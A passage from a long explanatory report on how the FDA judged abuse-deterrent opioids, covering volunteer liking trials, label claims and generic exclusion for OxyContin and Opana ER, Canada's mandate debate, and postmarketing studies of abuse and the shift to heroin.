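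The researchers also do the tampering, using the method that worked best in the laboratory. The result depends heavily on that choice. BioCentury's *Hydrocodone bitartrate ER* summarises a trial in which volunteers swallowed a deterrent hydrocodone tablet. Compared with a hydrocodone solution, the tablet reduced peak liking by at least half in 74% of volunteers when taken intact and 60% when chewed, but in only 9% when milled. The tablet would have looked like a strong deterrent if the researchers had tested only chewing and not milling.

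Preparing the product for the volunteers can also make it seem easier to abuse than it is. Someone at home has to find a method, spend time on it and risk wasting the drug, and many people may give up. Harris and colleagues expected this effort to deter people from snorting the new OxyContin, but volunteers who received a ready-made powder were spared it. The trial could therefore understate how well the product deters casual users and overstate how well it deters people who have more practice than the researchers at preparing it.

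Injection is even harder to study, because a trial can only simulate it. Embeda and Troxyca ER both contain an opioid and a sealed blocker. Volunteers who received a solution of the two drugs liked it less than the opioid alone. FDA accepted this as evidence of deterrence but said that, until data arrived from the market, it was unknown whether the result could predict less injecting. For oxymorphone, nobody knew how liking varied with the injected dose, so FDA's pharmacologist had to reason from the snorting results.

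FDA acknowledged in 2015 that more research was needed on the quantitative link between liking trials and abuse of the same products in the community, and on how large a difference in liking is clinically significant. Nobody could therefore calculate from the 17.5-point gap for Opana ER how many fewer people would snort it.

Webster and colleagues were more confident, writing that such trials "appear to successfully predict real-world reductions in abuse" and citing the fall in OxyContin abuse after the redesign. One product is weak evidence that the trials predict abuse, particularly when its trial was only modestly favourable. The evidence would be more convincing if products with larger reductions in liking also had larger reductions in abuse.

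The few results available don't show such a pattern. Inspirion Delivery Sciences, which developed a quick-acting oxycodone tablet called RoxyBond, reported in its *RoxyBond Briefing Document* (2017) that mean peak liking was 71 for the tampered tablet and 83 for the conventional one. Liking in excess of neutral was therefore 36% lower for RoxyBond, compared with reductions of 46% for Opana ER and 23% or 31% for OxyContin. The trials used different opioids, doses and volunteers, so these percentages cannot rank the products precisely. Even so, the largest reduction was for Opana ER, which FDA later asked its manufacturer to withdraw.

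Endo's finding about snorting may still be correct, since the later shift to injection is consistent with the tablet being less rewarding to snort. The volunteers in EN3288-114 rated powder that researchers gave them, so the trial could not measure how they would have used the tablet if left to choose.

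## What the labels were allowed to claim

A drug's label limits what its manufacturer can tell doctors. FDA accepts a claim about deterring abuse only if it is consistent with the label and supported by sound science. In its 2015 guidance, the agency gave sample wording for different kinds of evidence and distinguished predicting that a product will deter abuse from showing that it has.

### From evidence to wording

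The table paraphrases FDA's examples.

| Evidence | What the label can claim | Abuse it must still acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tampering | Expected to deter injection | Swallowing and snorting |
| Laboratory tampering and blood levels | Expected to deter injection, snorting and swallowing after tampering | Swallowing the intact product |
| Blood levels and drug liking, for a product with an opioid blocker | Expected to deter injection, snorting and swallowing | All three routes |
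| Studies after launch, together with earlier evidence | Abuse in the community fell, apparently because of the formulation | Snorting, injecting and swallowing the intact product |

Every label claim based on studies done before approval includes the word "expected" and lists the routes of abuse it covers. A tablet's label can therefore include a claim about injection but none about snorting.

To claim that abuse fell, a company has to show both the fall and its cause. FDA's sample sentence attributes the reduction to the product's formulation, which is hard to establish because doctors' training, policing and the supply of other drugs change at the same time. The agency said it would consider formal studies along with supporting information such as street prices.

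No company can have this evidence when FDA approves its drug. If FDA had required it, doctors would have waited years for any information about a new barrier. Because FDA allows predictions instead, a label can carry one for years before anyone knows whether it was right.

### Why there is no pass mark

FDA set no minimum deterrent effect because it expected companies to keep improving their products. A pass mark based on the early tablets would have given later companies little reason to do better. Instead, the agency expects each company to compare its new product with approved deterrent versions of the same opioid. If the new product is easier to tamper with, it may not get a deterrence claim.

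This is tougher on new products than on those already on sale. FDA said it expected companies to update their formulations as technology improved, but it did not list the arrival of a better competing product among the reasons for revising a label.

FDA may revise a label if market data fail to confirm the expected reduction in abuse, if people learn to defeat the barrier, or if users move to a riskier route. The last ground matters because a claim about snorting can remain accurate even if the product does more harm than before.

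### OxyContin in April 2013

Purdue applied for a deterrence label in September 2012, and FDA approved one on 16 April 2013. That day, according to FDA (2013), the agency also determined that the original tablet had left the market for safety reasons.

FDA had reviewed laboratory tests, studies of how much volunteers liked the drug, and early studies of abuse in the community. Only the first two made it into OxyContin's label, according to Citeline's *OxyContin’s Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*. In a 2013 Federal Register notice, *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug*, FDA wrote that the community studies "suggest, but do not confirm, a reduction in non-oral abuse". The label therefore described properties "expected to make abuse via injection difficult" and expected to reduce snorting. It also said that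 abuse by injection, snorting or mouth was still possible.

The decision on the original tablet had much larger consequences, because it determined whether other companies could sell generic copies. A company that wants to sell a generic drug can skip most of the clinical trials by referring to a product on FDA's list of approved drugs. If FDA finds that the manufacturer withdrew that product for reasons of safety or effectiveness, it removes the product from the list and refuses copies of it. Since 2010, several parties had petitioned FDA to decide whether Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for either of those reasons.

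FDA reasoned that the two tablets had the same therapeutic benefits but that the original had more potential for abuse by certain routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. This argument doesn't require proof that abuse had fallen, because if two drugs help patients equally, even a modest expected reduction in abuse favours the newer one. But FDA's notice did not discuss price, which also matters to patients. FDA barred companies from copying the original tablet, although the new tablet's label gave doctors only a hedged prediction that it would reduce abuse.

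The timing was valuable to Purdue. Karst (2013), in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*, noted that a patent on the original tablet was due to expire that same day. FDA later moved to withdraw its approval of the original tablet, and Purdue waived its right to a hearing, according to FDA's notice.

### Opana ER in May 2013

Endo sought the same result in August 2012, when it petitioned FDA to refuse any pending generic copies of the original Opana ER tablet and withdraw approval of existing ones, according to FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013). Endo cited company data showing 79% less abuse of the new tablet than of generics without tamper resistance, according to GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics*.

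In February 2013 Endo also reapplied for a deterrence label, submitting the same studies that FDA had decided in 2011 did not support one, plus preliminary data from the market. FDA denied the petition in May and, as BioCentury's *FDA denies Endo petition* reported, turned down the label as well.

FDA Law Blog quotes the agency's reasons. The new tablet resisted crushing better than the original, but chewing and other simple tampering could still release the drug too fast, and people could prepare it for snorting with commonly available tools. *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that FDA also found Endo's market data weak because the sample was small, the data misclassified which drugs people had taken, and the baseline rate of abuse was "possibly artificially elevated". An inflated baseline can make a product appear to reduce abuse even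 if it doesn't.

Endo applied again in January 2016, this time only for a claim about snorting. By then FDA was concerned about the shift to injection and planned to consult its advisers, but Endo withdrew the application that August.

### Did FDA treat the two companies consistently?

FDA said it had better evidence for OxyContin. According to the reply quoted by FDA Law Blog, all four kinds of evidence together showed that the original OxyContin had more potential for abuse by snorting than the new one. Endo's market data were less mature. Purdue had also tested its new tablet against the original in volunteers, which is the comparison needed to decide whether the original was worse. For Opana ER, the one direct laboratory comparison suggested that the new tablet was easier to inject.

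That seems enough to justify different decisions, but the evidence wasn't the only difference between the cases. Two generic versions of the original Opana ER were already on the market, so granting Endo's petition would have meant removing them. Gaffney suggested that this could have led FDA to hold Endo to a higher standard, although the agency did not give it as a reason.

FDA was also under political pressure. Harold Rogers, who chaired the congressional committee that approves FDA's budget, had threatened the agency with "consequences" if it allowed generic copies of OxyContin. He complained again after the Opana ER decision. This pressure might have helped Purdue, but it can't explain why FDA refused Endo less than a month later.

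### What a label was worth

Opana ER had sales of $384 million in 2011. GaBI Online reported that Endo estimated it could lose up to $120 million in 2013 sales if its petition failed and more generics entered the market as a result. That is almost a third of the 2011 figure, and it gives some idea of what Purdue gained by winning.

FDA also gave Purdue three years of exclusivity, until April 2016, but only for the label information about snorting, because the liking trial had supported nothing else. The last volunteer finished that trial three days after FDA approved the tablet, so the trial could not have supported the approval.

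Even this narrow kind of exclusivity can keep useful information from doctors. When FDA approved Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, in January 2017, it had evidence that the tablet could be expected to reduce snorting. It left this evidence off the label because a rival product, Morphabond ER, held exclusivity for such information, and added it only after the exclusivity expired. Until then, doctors comparing the two labels could not have known whether Arymo ER had failed the test or FDA was barred from printing the result.

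Deterrence wording did not guarantee sales. In November 2018, FDA counted ten opioids with such labels:

- OxyContin, Xtampza ER, Targiniq, Troxyca ER and RoxyBond, which contain oxycodone
- Embeda, Morphabond ER and Arymo ER, which contain morphine
- Hysingla ER and Vantrela ER, which contain hydrocodone

FDA already listed Targiniq and Arymo ER as discontinued, and the approvals for Troxyca ER and Vantrela ER had been withdrawn. Judy Staffa, an FDA surveillance official, said there had not been much uptake of deterrent products, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA committee rejects oxycodegol, new opioid designed for less abuse*. OxyContin had the largest share of this market, but it was a famous brand before the redesign, so its label may have contributed little to that share. Protection from generic copies was probably worth more to Purdue than the label's wording.

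### What doctors might think it means

FDA warned its advisers in bold type in its 2018 briefing that abuse-deterrent opioids are not less addictive than other opioids. NCHR had said that many doctors believed they were less addictive.

The term "abuse-deterrent" sounds as if it covers every route of abuse, although the detailed wording on a label is limited to particular routes. OxyContin's label discloses that nearly half of the volunteers had no reduction in liking, but a doctor has to reach section 9.2 of a long document to find this. In 2015 the FDA called for research on a simple chart that would show prescribers how much a product affects abuse by each route. Such a chart would be a better guide than using the same adjective for every product.

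Purdue's advertising in Canada made a limited finding sound much bigger. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company promoted OxyNEO, the Canadian name for the redesigned OxyContin. Brochures called it "far safer", with an asterisk leading to small print that said the clinical significance of the results had not been established. In 2014 the company ran eight advertisements in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* promoting the drug as "a recommended first-line option for severe pain". Resistance to crushing is no reason to choose an opioid first. If such advertising persuaded doctors to prescribe more of the drug, it would expose more patients to the risks that the redesign leaves unchanged.

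### Are the labels worth having?

The best argument for allowing these label claims is that they give companies a reason to build and test better barriers. If every manufacturer could call its tablet abuse-deterrent, or none could, a company would gain little by paying for careful trials. FDA also compares new products with existing ones, which gives later companies a reason to improve on them.

A label can also describe failed tests. In February 2018, FDA approved Apadaz, a quick-acting opioid combined with acetaminophen, with a label describing studies that had failed to show deterrence. The agency said that prescribers need to know when a product intended to deter abuse does not show those properties. A similar disclosure would have been useful for Opana ER. FDA had refused Endo's claim, but according to Gaffney, FDA's 2013 reply said that the abuse sections of the old and new labels were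 "virtually identical". A doctor who had heard that the new tablet was crush-resistant would not have learned from its label that FDA doubted the barrier. FDA would have had to word such a warning carefully, because a statement that the tablet was easier to inject could also have alerted people who wanted to inject it.

The case against the labels is that nobody knew how accurate the predictions behind them were. "We label based on what we expect from the premarket data," Staffa told FDA's advisers, adding that the agency didn't really know how those expectations translated into what happened on the market. The Hospitalist also quotes Steve Meisel, one of the advisers, as saying that "we don't know whether any of the [ADF] stuff makes a difference" (ADF stands for abuse-deterrent formulation). They were discussing Aximris XR, an oxycodone product for which FDA staff could document deterrence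 only against injection. Several advisers doubted that this was clinically meaningful, although FDA's guidance allows a label claim for a single route of abuse.

This objection is strong, but it applies mainly to leaving predictions in place without checking them. FDA requires companies that make these claims to study abuse after launch, but the studies take years. Purdue was the first company to submit all of its required data, and FDA was still reviewing them when Staffa spoke.

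### Canada considers a mandate

Canadian politicians debated going much further and requiring deterrent designs by law. Purdue had replaced OxyContin with OxyNEO in 2012, as its Canadian patent was about to expire, and six companies then began making generic versions of OxyContin. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues analysed the parliamentary debates that followed. In the House of Commons health committee, nine witnesses supported deterrent designs, five were sceptical and four had mixed views. The committee recommended only that the regulator, Health Canada, consider the merits of these designs. A Senate committee wanted to make them a condition of approval for every prescription opioid with potential for abuse.

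Supporters argued that deterrent designs would protect legitimate patients while reducing misuse and diversion to the illegal market. Opponents questioned how well the designs worked and distrusted Purdue because of its role in the opioid crisis. They also warned that people might turn to more dangerous illegal drugs. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues note that snorting and injecting prescription tablets were not a factor in most Canadian opioid-related deaths, so even a design that completely prevented both would not have prevented most of those deaths. Deterrent products also cost far more than standard ones.

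Health Canada proposed regulations in 2015, but the Liberal government abandoned them the next year. While in opposition, the Liberals had recommended replacing generic OxyContin with OxyNEO in some federal programmes. Bill C-307 also failed in 2016–2017.

The study is good evidence of how politicians framed the issue and how heavily Purdue promoted its product. It can't show that the promotion changed anyone's vote, and the mandate that would have helped Purdue never passed. The study also describes the United States as having mandated deterrent designs in 2010, but FDA only approved the new OxyContin that year and did not require other manufacturers to follow.

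A mandate for abuse-deterrent designs should need stronger evidence than "expected to deter" because, unlike a label, it stops doctors from choosing a conventional product and guarantees a market for companies with deterrent designs. Canadian politicians were considering a mandate before anyone had settled whether the redesign reduced harm overall.

### The labels in 2026

The FDA still encourages abuse-deterrent designs. Its public page now has a section for generic opioids with abuse-deterrence labels, none of which existed in November 2018.

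OxyContin's claim changed very little in its first six years. The October 2019 label has the same conclusions as the one FDA approved in 2013, including the statement that FDA might update the section when epidemiological data became available. FDA's advisers reviewed those data in 2020, and a label change was then one option, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Formulation Voted Beneficial By FDA Panel, But Questions Remain*. They found a meaningful reduction in non-oral abuse but no evidence of fewer overdoses, so the data could at most have supported a claim limited to certain routes of abuse.

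FDA has since revised opioid labels for other reasons. Worst Pills, Best Pills describes 2020 changes that encouraged doctors to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and 2023 warnings about high doses and long treatment. FDA (2025) then required more information about the risks of long-term use.

OxyContin now belongs to Knoa Pharma, whose name replaces Purdue's on the current label, *OXYCONTIN (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets* (2026). Readers can check Section 9.2 of the label to see whether FDA has upgraded "expected to reduce" to a claim that the redesign reduced abuse.

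## Tracking OxyContin abuse after the redesign

Purdue needed Category 4 evidence to claim that the new OxyContin had reduced abuse, rather than just that FDA expected it to. Researchers gather this evidence after launch, with far less control than in a trial. By December 2010, four months after the switch, the new tablets accounted for 91% of OxyContin prescriptions, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), a study Purdue paid for. No comparable group of Americans kept getting the old tablet, so researchers could only compare the years before and after the switch and try to work out how much of the difference came from the new tablet.

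### What researchers count, and where

In its 2015 guidance, FDA asks for data on outcomes that matter to health, such as abuse by a particular route, addiction, overdose and death. It asks for both total abuse and abuse by each route, so that a shift from one route to another is not mistaken for a success.

Nobody keeps a register of people who abuse opioids, so researchers use sources that each cover a different group of them, such as treatment centres and the records of poison centres, which take calls about overdoses and other harmful exposures. In 2013 RADARS, a surveillance system that tracks prescription drug abuse, reported early results from several of these sources. Poison-centre cases involving the new OxyContin and Opana ER had fallen by 30% to 68%. Among people entering treatment, reports of OxyContin abuse had fallen by 20%, but reports of Opana ER abuse had not fallen. A survey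 of college students showed no change. A company could therefore have made its new version look much more effective by quoting only the poison-centre results.

Researchers also need comparators, which in these studies are other opioids that were not redesigned at the time. If hydrocodone abuse falls as fast as OxyContin abuse, the cause is probably something that affected both drugs. But people who give up OxyContin may switch to the comparator, which would raise the comparator's abuse figures and make the redesign look more successful than it was.

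### Per person or per tablet

A count of abuse reports means little until researchers divide it by something. They can divide by the number of people surveyed, which measures how common the abuse is, or by the number of tablets that pharmacies dispensed, which measures how much abuse there is for a given supply. When sales fall, the two rates can point in opposite directions. The figures here are invented:

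| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Tablets dispensed | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | −50% |
| People reporting abuse | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Reports per 1,000 people surveyed | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Reports per 100,000 tablets | 10 | 12 | +20% |

If reports fall by a fraction a and sales fall by a fraction s, the rate per tablet changes by (1 − a)/(1 − s) − 1. The rate rises whenever sales fall by a larger fraction than reports.

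Which rate gives the right answer depends on why sales fell. Suppose police closed the clinics that supplied half the tablets. Abuse then fell because there was less to abuse, and the rate per person would wrongly credit the redesign. But suppose sales fell because people who used to crush the tablets stopped buying them. In that case the lost sales are part of the redesign's effect, and dividing by tablets hides it. Purdue's researchers made the second point in their 2023 paper, and it is a fair one, although it also happens to favour Purdue. FDA's guidance asks for both rates. (An AI company that reports misuse per account or per conversation faces a similar choice.)

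### The treatment-centre study, 3051-1

FDA required Purdue to carry out four studies, numbered 3051-1 to 3051-4. The first used a computer questionnaire that adults complete when a clinic or other service assesses them for drug problems. They report which opioids they abused in the past 30 days and by which routes, and photographs and slang names help them identify the products.

The researchers kept only the 34 sites, in ten states, that had sent in at least one assessment every quarter, which left 66,897 assessments. They compared July 2008 to June 2010 with January 2011 to December 2014, leaving out the six months in which the new tablet replaced the old. The comparison drugs were extended-release morphine, quick-acting hydrocodone combinations, and a mixed group that included quick-acting oxycodone and extended-release oxymorphone.

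| Change in snorting and injecting OxyContin | Per assessment | Per tablet dispensed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change, from the last quarter before to the first quarter after | −52.1% | −32.2% |
| Average change over the whole period | −30.7% | −29.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | −46.9% to −9.5% | −37.5% to −20.1% |

Abuse fell both per assessment and per tablet, so the reversal in the invented example did not happen here. The immediate drop was much larger per assessment than per tablet, as one would expect if fewer OxyContin tablets were being dispensed. The 52% and 31% figures differ because abuse had been rising before the switch, which made the last quarter before it unusually bad, or because abuse rose again somewhat after the first drop, or both. People who quote the study should say which figure they mean.

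The sites recorded more reports of snorting or injecting OxyContin per year after the switch, with 989 in the two years before it and 2,866 in the four years after. The share of assessments with such reports still fell by 31%, so the sites must have been assessing roughly twice as many people a year. If the newcomers had milder drug problems, the share would fall even if nobody changed their behaviour. For example, drink- or drug-driving cases made up about a fifth of all assessments but under 3% of the people who reported abusing the studied opioids.

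The comparators help here, because an influx of milder cases would dilute their figures as well. Reports of hydrocodone abuse rose almost fivefold between the two periods while OxyContin reports rose almost threefold, so OxyContin reports fell by about 41% relative to hydrocodone, which dilution can't explain. Relative to the mixed group, the same calculation gives a fall of only 9%. This rough check ignores the researchers' statistical models, and on their per-tablet measure, abuse of the mixed group's drugs rose significantly, which makes the contrast with OxyContin much sharper. Still, the size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison drugs.

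FDA's reviewers called the treatment-centre evidence that the redesign reduced abuse by non-oral routes "fairly compelling". They added that it applied mainly to a narrow population with advanced drug problems, according to *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. People in that population reported abusing about six to eight different prescription opioids in the past month, so losing one was probably only an inconvenience for many of them.

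### The other three required studies

Study 3051-2 used 308,465 calls to US poison centres about intentional exposures to opioids. Calls involving OxyContin fell by up to 28% immediately after the redesign, but FDA concluded that it was unclear whether the new tablet or other trends at the time had caused the drop, as The Hospitalist (2020) reported. Poison-centre data have the advantage of recording actual medical events, but only when someone calls, so a person who dies alone at home may never be counted. The caller also has to know which drug the person took.

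Study 3051-3 surveyed 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment programmes. OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% compared with other opioids. The survey did not record how people had taken the drug, which is a serious gap because the tablet was designed to stop people from snorting and injecting it. FDA found the results mixed and not compelling.

These two studies compared OxyContin with drugs much like those in the first, mostly conventional forms of oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone, hydromorphone or morphine. The analyses in the four studies ran from two years before the redesign to as much as five years after it.

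Study 3051-4 used insurance claims to track overdoses among people with Medicaid or commercial insurance, of whom 297,836 had received OxyContin and 659,673 had received a comparator such as morphine, methadone or fentanyl patches. It found no evidence that the redesign had changed the rate of overdoses, fatal or not.

This result is disappointing for Purdue, but it is weaker evidence that the redesign failed than it first appears. Insurance records identify the person who collected the prescription, so the study largely misses people who buy tablets from patients, crush them and overdose, even though the redesign was aimed at them. Most patients who collect OxyContin never tamper with it, so even a very good barrier would do little to lower their overdose rate. A study of this kind could have revealed a large benefit to patients, but it could not show what had happened to everyone else who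 took the drug.

### The September 2020 meeting

On 10 and 11 September 2020, two FDA advisory committees met online to discuss the four studies. FDA asked them whether the studies, together with published research, had shown a meaningful reduction in abuse, misuse and overdose. The agency's reviewers had already given their view in a briefing document. According to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*, they thought the redesign had reduced non-oral abuse of OxyContin but found no robust evidence of a meaningful reduction in overall abuse. They said it was unclear whether the redesign had reduced opioid overdoses or had benefited public health on balance.

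The committees largely agreed. They voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the redesign had meaningfully reduced abuse by non-oral routes. Only two of the 28 members thought it had reduced overall abuse, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses.

Support in the first vote was weaker than the margin suggests. Most members who voted yes cited the same questionnaire, study 3051-1, and few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Jon Zibbell, a public health scientist who voted no, complained that there had been years in which "so many of us could have done some amazing studies".

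Members also could not agree on how large a reduction had to be to count as meaningful, a threshold FDA had declined to set in 2015. Two members could accept every figure in study 3051-1 and still vote differently if one thought a 25% reduction was enough and the other wanted 50%. Members also left open whether the redesign affected addiction, which Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* called the "million-dollar" question. None of the four studies measured how many people became addicted.

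### What people did instead

A percentage fall in abuse doesn't show what people did instead. Some may have stopped taking opioids, while others may have swallowed the tablet, found a way around the barrier or taken up another drug. Theodore Cicero, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, and his colleagues asked people entering treatment for opioid dependence what they had done.

Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, reported surveys of 2,566 people. Before the redesign, 35.6% named OxyContin as their main drug of abuse, and 21 months after it only 12.8% did. The share who had used it to get high at all in the past month fell less, from 47.4% to 30.0%. Of 103 people the researchers interviewed in more depth, 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, and 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet.

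Cicero and Ellis (2015) followed this up in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, which covers 10,784 people. Past-month abuse of OxyContin fell from 45.1% in early 2009 to 26.0% in late 2012, then leveled off and was 26.7% in the first half of 2014. A study that ended in 2012 would not have shown that the decline had stopped.

Interviews with 88 people who had used both versions help to explain that floor:

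- 38 (43%) had moved from snorting or injecting to swallowing.
- 30 (34%) had defeated the barrier and still snorted or injected.
- 20 (23%) had only ever swallowed it.

That makes 68 people who used to snort or inject OxyContin, of whom 44% still did. The sample is small, and people who gave up the drug as soon as the tablet changed had no experience of the new version to report, so this isn't an estimate of how often the barrier fails. But the interviews show how the committees could reasonably accept the claim about non-oral abuse and reject the one about overall abuse. The 38 who switched to swallowing reduced non-oral abuse but left overall abuse unchanged. They may well be better off, since swallowing avoids the infections that come with shared needles.

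### Watching the forums

People who abuse drugs also discuss them online, which gives researchers an early view of how users adapt. For *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions to the Introduction of Reformulated OxyContin to Deter Abuse* (2014), McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues collected posts about the drug from before and after the redesign. Some of the researchers worked for Purdue. The team examined users' opinions of the new tablet and the methods they shared for getting around it, and judged 32 of these methods feasible.

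Company chemists would probably not have tried all 32. Forum posts come from actual users, appear within days, and cost little to collect. They seem to be the best source in this section for finding out how a barrier fails.

Forum posts are a poor source for finding out how often the redesigned tablet fails. Thirty-two methods may mean that the tablet is easy to defeat, or that no method works well enough for people to stop looking. The number of posts is not a measure of use, because one person can post the same recipe many times and thousands can use it without posting. People who write on drug forums are also likely to be more determined than most, and nobody checks whether they have done what they describe. A manufacturer can use the reported methods to decide what to test next, but finding out how many people use them still requires asking a defined group, as Cicero did.

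### Purdue's case and its critics'

Purdue's researchers argued that the studies should be read together. Each used data collected for another purpose and had its own biases, so agreement between them would be hard to explain unless the redesign had worked. Non-oral abuse fell quickly, the timing matched the redesign, and the comparators did not follow the same path. The researchers also wrote that nobody expected the new tablet to reduce abuse of other drugs or overall opioid abuse. On this view, the tablet did what it was designed to do, and it is unfair to fault it for not ending an epidemic.

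Public Citizen told the committees that the four studies did not show the new tablet to be any safer than the old one. In its newsletter, the group stressed that some people had switched to other opioids, legal or illegal, and that overdoses from those drugs may have outnumbered any that the redesign prevented. It also described a survey of 320 prescribers, attached to FDA's briefing document, in which nearly half wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive or had been proven to reduce oral abuse.

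Much of this dispute is about which question to ask. Purdue's narrower question, whether the redesign reduced snorting and injecting, matches what the tablet can physically do. But FDA had also required Purdue to study overdose, death and addiction, and the public cares far more about those outcomes than about how people take one brand of oxycodone. Purdue can fairly say that its barrier worked against snorting and injecting, but it shouldn't let anyone infer from this that fewer people died.

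### Could something else explain the fall?

When Purdue redesigned its tablet, police and regulators were closing pill mills, which are clinics that hand out opioid prescriptions with little medical justification. Treatment centres were also opening, and states were setting up databases that let doctors see a patient's other prescriptions. Any of these changes could have reduced OxyContin abuse even without the redesign.

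The timing suggests that this is not the full explanation. Non-oral abuse of OxyContin had dropped sharply by early 2011, but opioid prescribing in the United States did not peak until 2012, when pharmacies filled about 260 million prescriptions. Florida, the best-known centre of the pill-mill trade, passed its toughest law against these clinics in mid-2011. Prescription databases were introduced state by state, so they should have produced a slow decline across many opioids. The immediate drop is therefore better evidence of the redesign's effect than the four-year average, which also includes the effects of later changes.

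Pill mills still complicate the comparisons. Many of them sold large amounts of quick-acting oxycodone, which belongs to the mixed group in study 3051-1. A crackdown would have lowered that group's figures too, which may be why OxyContin doesn't stand out from it in the raw counts. Some patients who disliked the new OxyContin may also have asked for quick-acting oxycodone, which would have raised the same figures. Nobody can separate these effects with the study's data.

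Mistaken reports are less of a concern in the treatment-centre study than in the poison-centre data. The questionnaire showed people pictures, and the researchers counted both "old" and "reformulated" OxyContin after the switch, so confusing the two did not affect the total. Confusing OxyContin with a generic version would still affect it. People who bought tablets on the street may not have known what they had, and may have reported fewer of them as OxyContin once the familiar tablet was gone.

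Changes in who was surveyed matter more. Keeping only sites that reported every quarter was a sensible precaution, but the people surveyed at those sites could still change. Repeating the analysis with 175 sites in 23 states gave similar figures for OxyContin but different ones for the comparison drugs. This is reassuring about the fall in OxyContin abuse, but less so about how far that fall exceeded the trend in other drugs.

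Purdue paid for the treatment-centre study, employed one of its authors while the work was being done, and paid for editorial help with the published version. According to the FDA agenda, Richard Dart, the director of RADARS, spoke about real-world evidence at the meeting as part of Purdue's presentation. Company funding is a good reason to look hard at the choice of comparators and headline figures, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. FDA helped to design the required studies, its staff reviewed them independently, and one of the four produced results unfavourable to the company.

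Purdue's argument also depends on the studies being more independent of each other than they are. Cicero's surveys were one of the RADARS programmes, and study 3051-3 drew on RADARS treatment programmes too, so their agreement does not count as two separate confirmations.

The redesign probably reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin among people with serious drug problems, perhaps by about a third and possibly by more at first. The direction and timing of the change are consistent across several imperfect sources, and the tablet's design gives a reason to expect it. The evidence for a fall in overall abuse is much weaker, because so many people could still swallow the tablet. These four studies are not enough to show that the redesign saved lives, and any such claim would also need to account for the people who moved to heroin.

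### Why it took ten years

Purdue had early market data within about two years of the redesign and included them in its 2012 label application, according to an FDA document. But FDA had no settled method for judging such data and did not publish final guidance until 2015.

That year FDA also canceled an advisory meeting on OxyContin's performance in the market, according to Citeline's *Does Purdue’s Reformulated OxyContin ER Really Deter Abuse?*. Purdue had withdrawn an application that sought to show "real-world" prevention of abuse, and it waited more than four years to resubmit, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's version of the article. FDA meanwhile replaced its general requirement with the four formal studies, issued in 2016.

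By then, most of the period that those studies would examine was over. Study 3051-1 collected its last questionnaire in December 2014, almost six years before the committees voted. Citeline's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reported that by late 2018 Purdue had submitted two of the four studies and FDA's advisers kept asking where the evidence was. A group of 13 companies had completed six other studies of extended-release opioids by that time.

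Some of the delay was unavoidable. Abuse levelled off only after two years or so, and an earlier answer would have been too favourable. But Purdue also had little reason to hurry, because it already had a deterrence label and protection from generic copies of the old tablet, and a poor result could have put both at risk. FDA could have set a deadline with consequences, for instance by letting the label claim expire unless market data confirmed it by then.

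The question had also broadened. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, told FDA to take "a comprehensive, systems approach" to the public health effects of opioids, as Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023) describes. The 2020 meeting therefore included a talk on the wider effects of the redesign. But the required studies followed OxyContin, so someone who had switched to another drug might appear in them only as one fewer report of OxyContin abuse. Researchers also couldn't improve the baseline, because FDA settled on the four studies in 2016, six years too late to ask people who were crushing the old tablets what they would do if they couldn't.

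## Heroin, hepatitis C and other substitution effects

Substitution is a switch from the protected product to a different drug. Death certificates are better for detecting it than FDA's required studies because the certificates list the drugs involved in an overdose, whatever the person used to take.

The US rate of deaths involving heroin changed little from 1999 to 2010, then more than tripled by 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing fits the redesign, but the crackdown on pill mills and many of the new prescription databases date from the same years. Economists have tried to separate their effects by comparing states.

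### Comparing states

The new OxyContin reached every state at once, but people in some states had abused the drug much more than people in others. If the redesign pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin abuse had been most common. Economists call this kind of comparison a natural experiment because it uses differences between places that researchers did not create.

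Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, measured each state's exposure to the redesign by its rate of non-medical OxyContin use in a national household survey from 2004 to 2009. Non-medical use means taking the drug in the past year without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused, which is slightly broader than FDA's definition of abuse. The rate ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. For deaths, they used national death certificate data from 1999 to 2013.

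Their basic model is:

D(s,t) = a(s) + g(t) + δ(t) × E(s) + error

D is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and E is the state's exposure in percentage points. a(s) accounts for anything about a state that stays the same over time, and g(t) accounts for anything that affects all states equally in a given year, such as a national fall in the price of heroin. δ(t) is the change in the heroin death rate since 2009 associated with each extra percentage point of exposure. If the redesign increased heroin deaths, δ should be near zero before 2010 and rise afterwards.

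This reading depends on three assumptions:

- Non-medical use of OxyContin fell further in the states where it had been more common.
- Without the redesign, heroin deaths would have followed parallel paths in high-exposure and low-exposure states.
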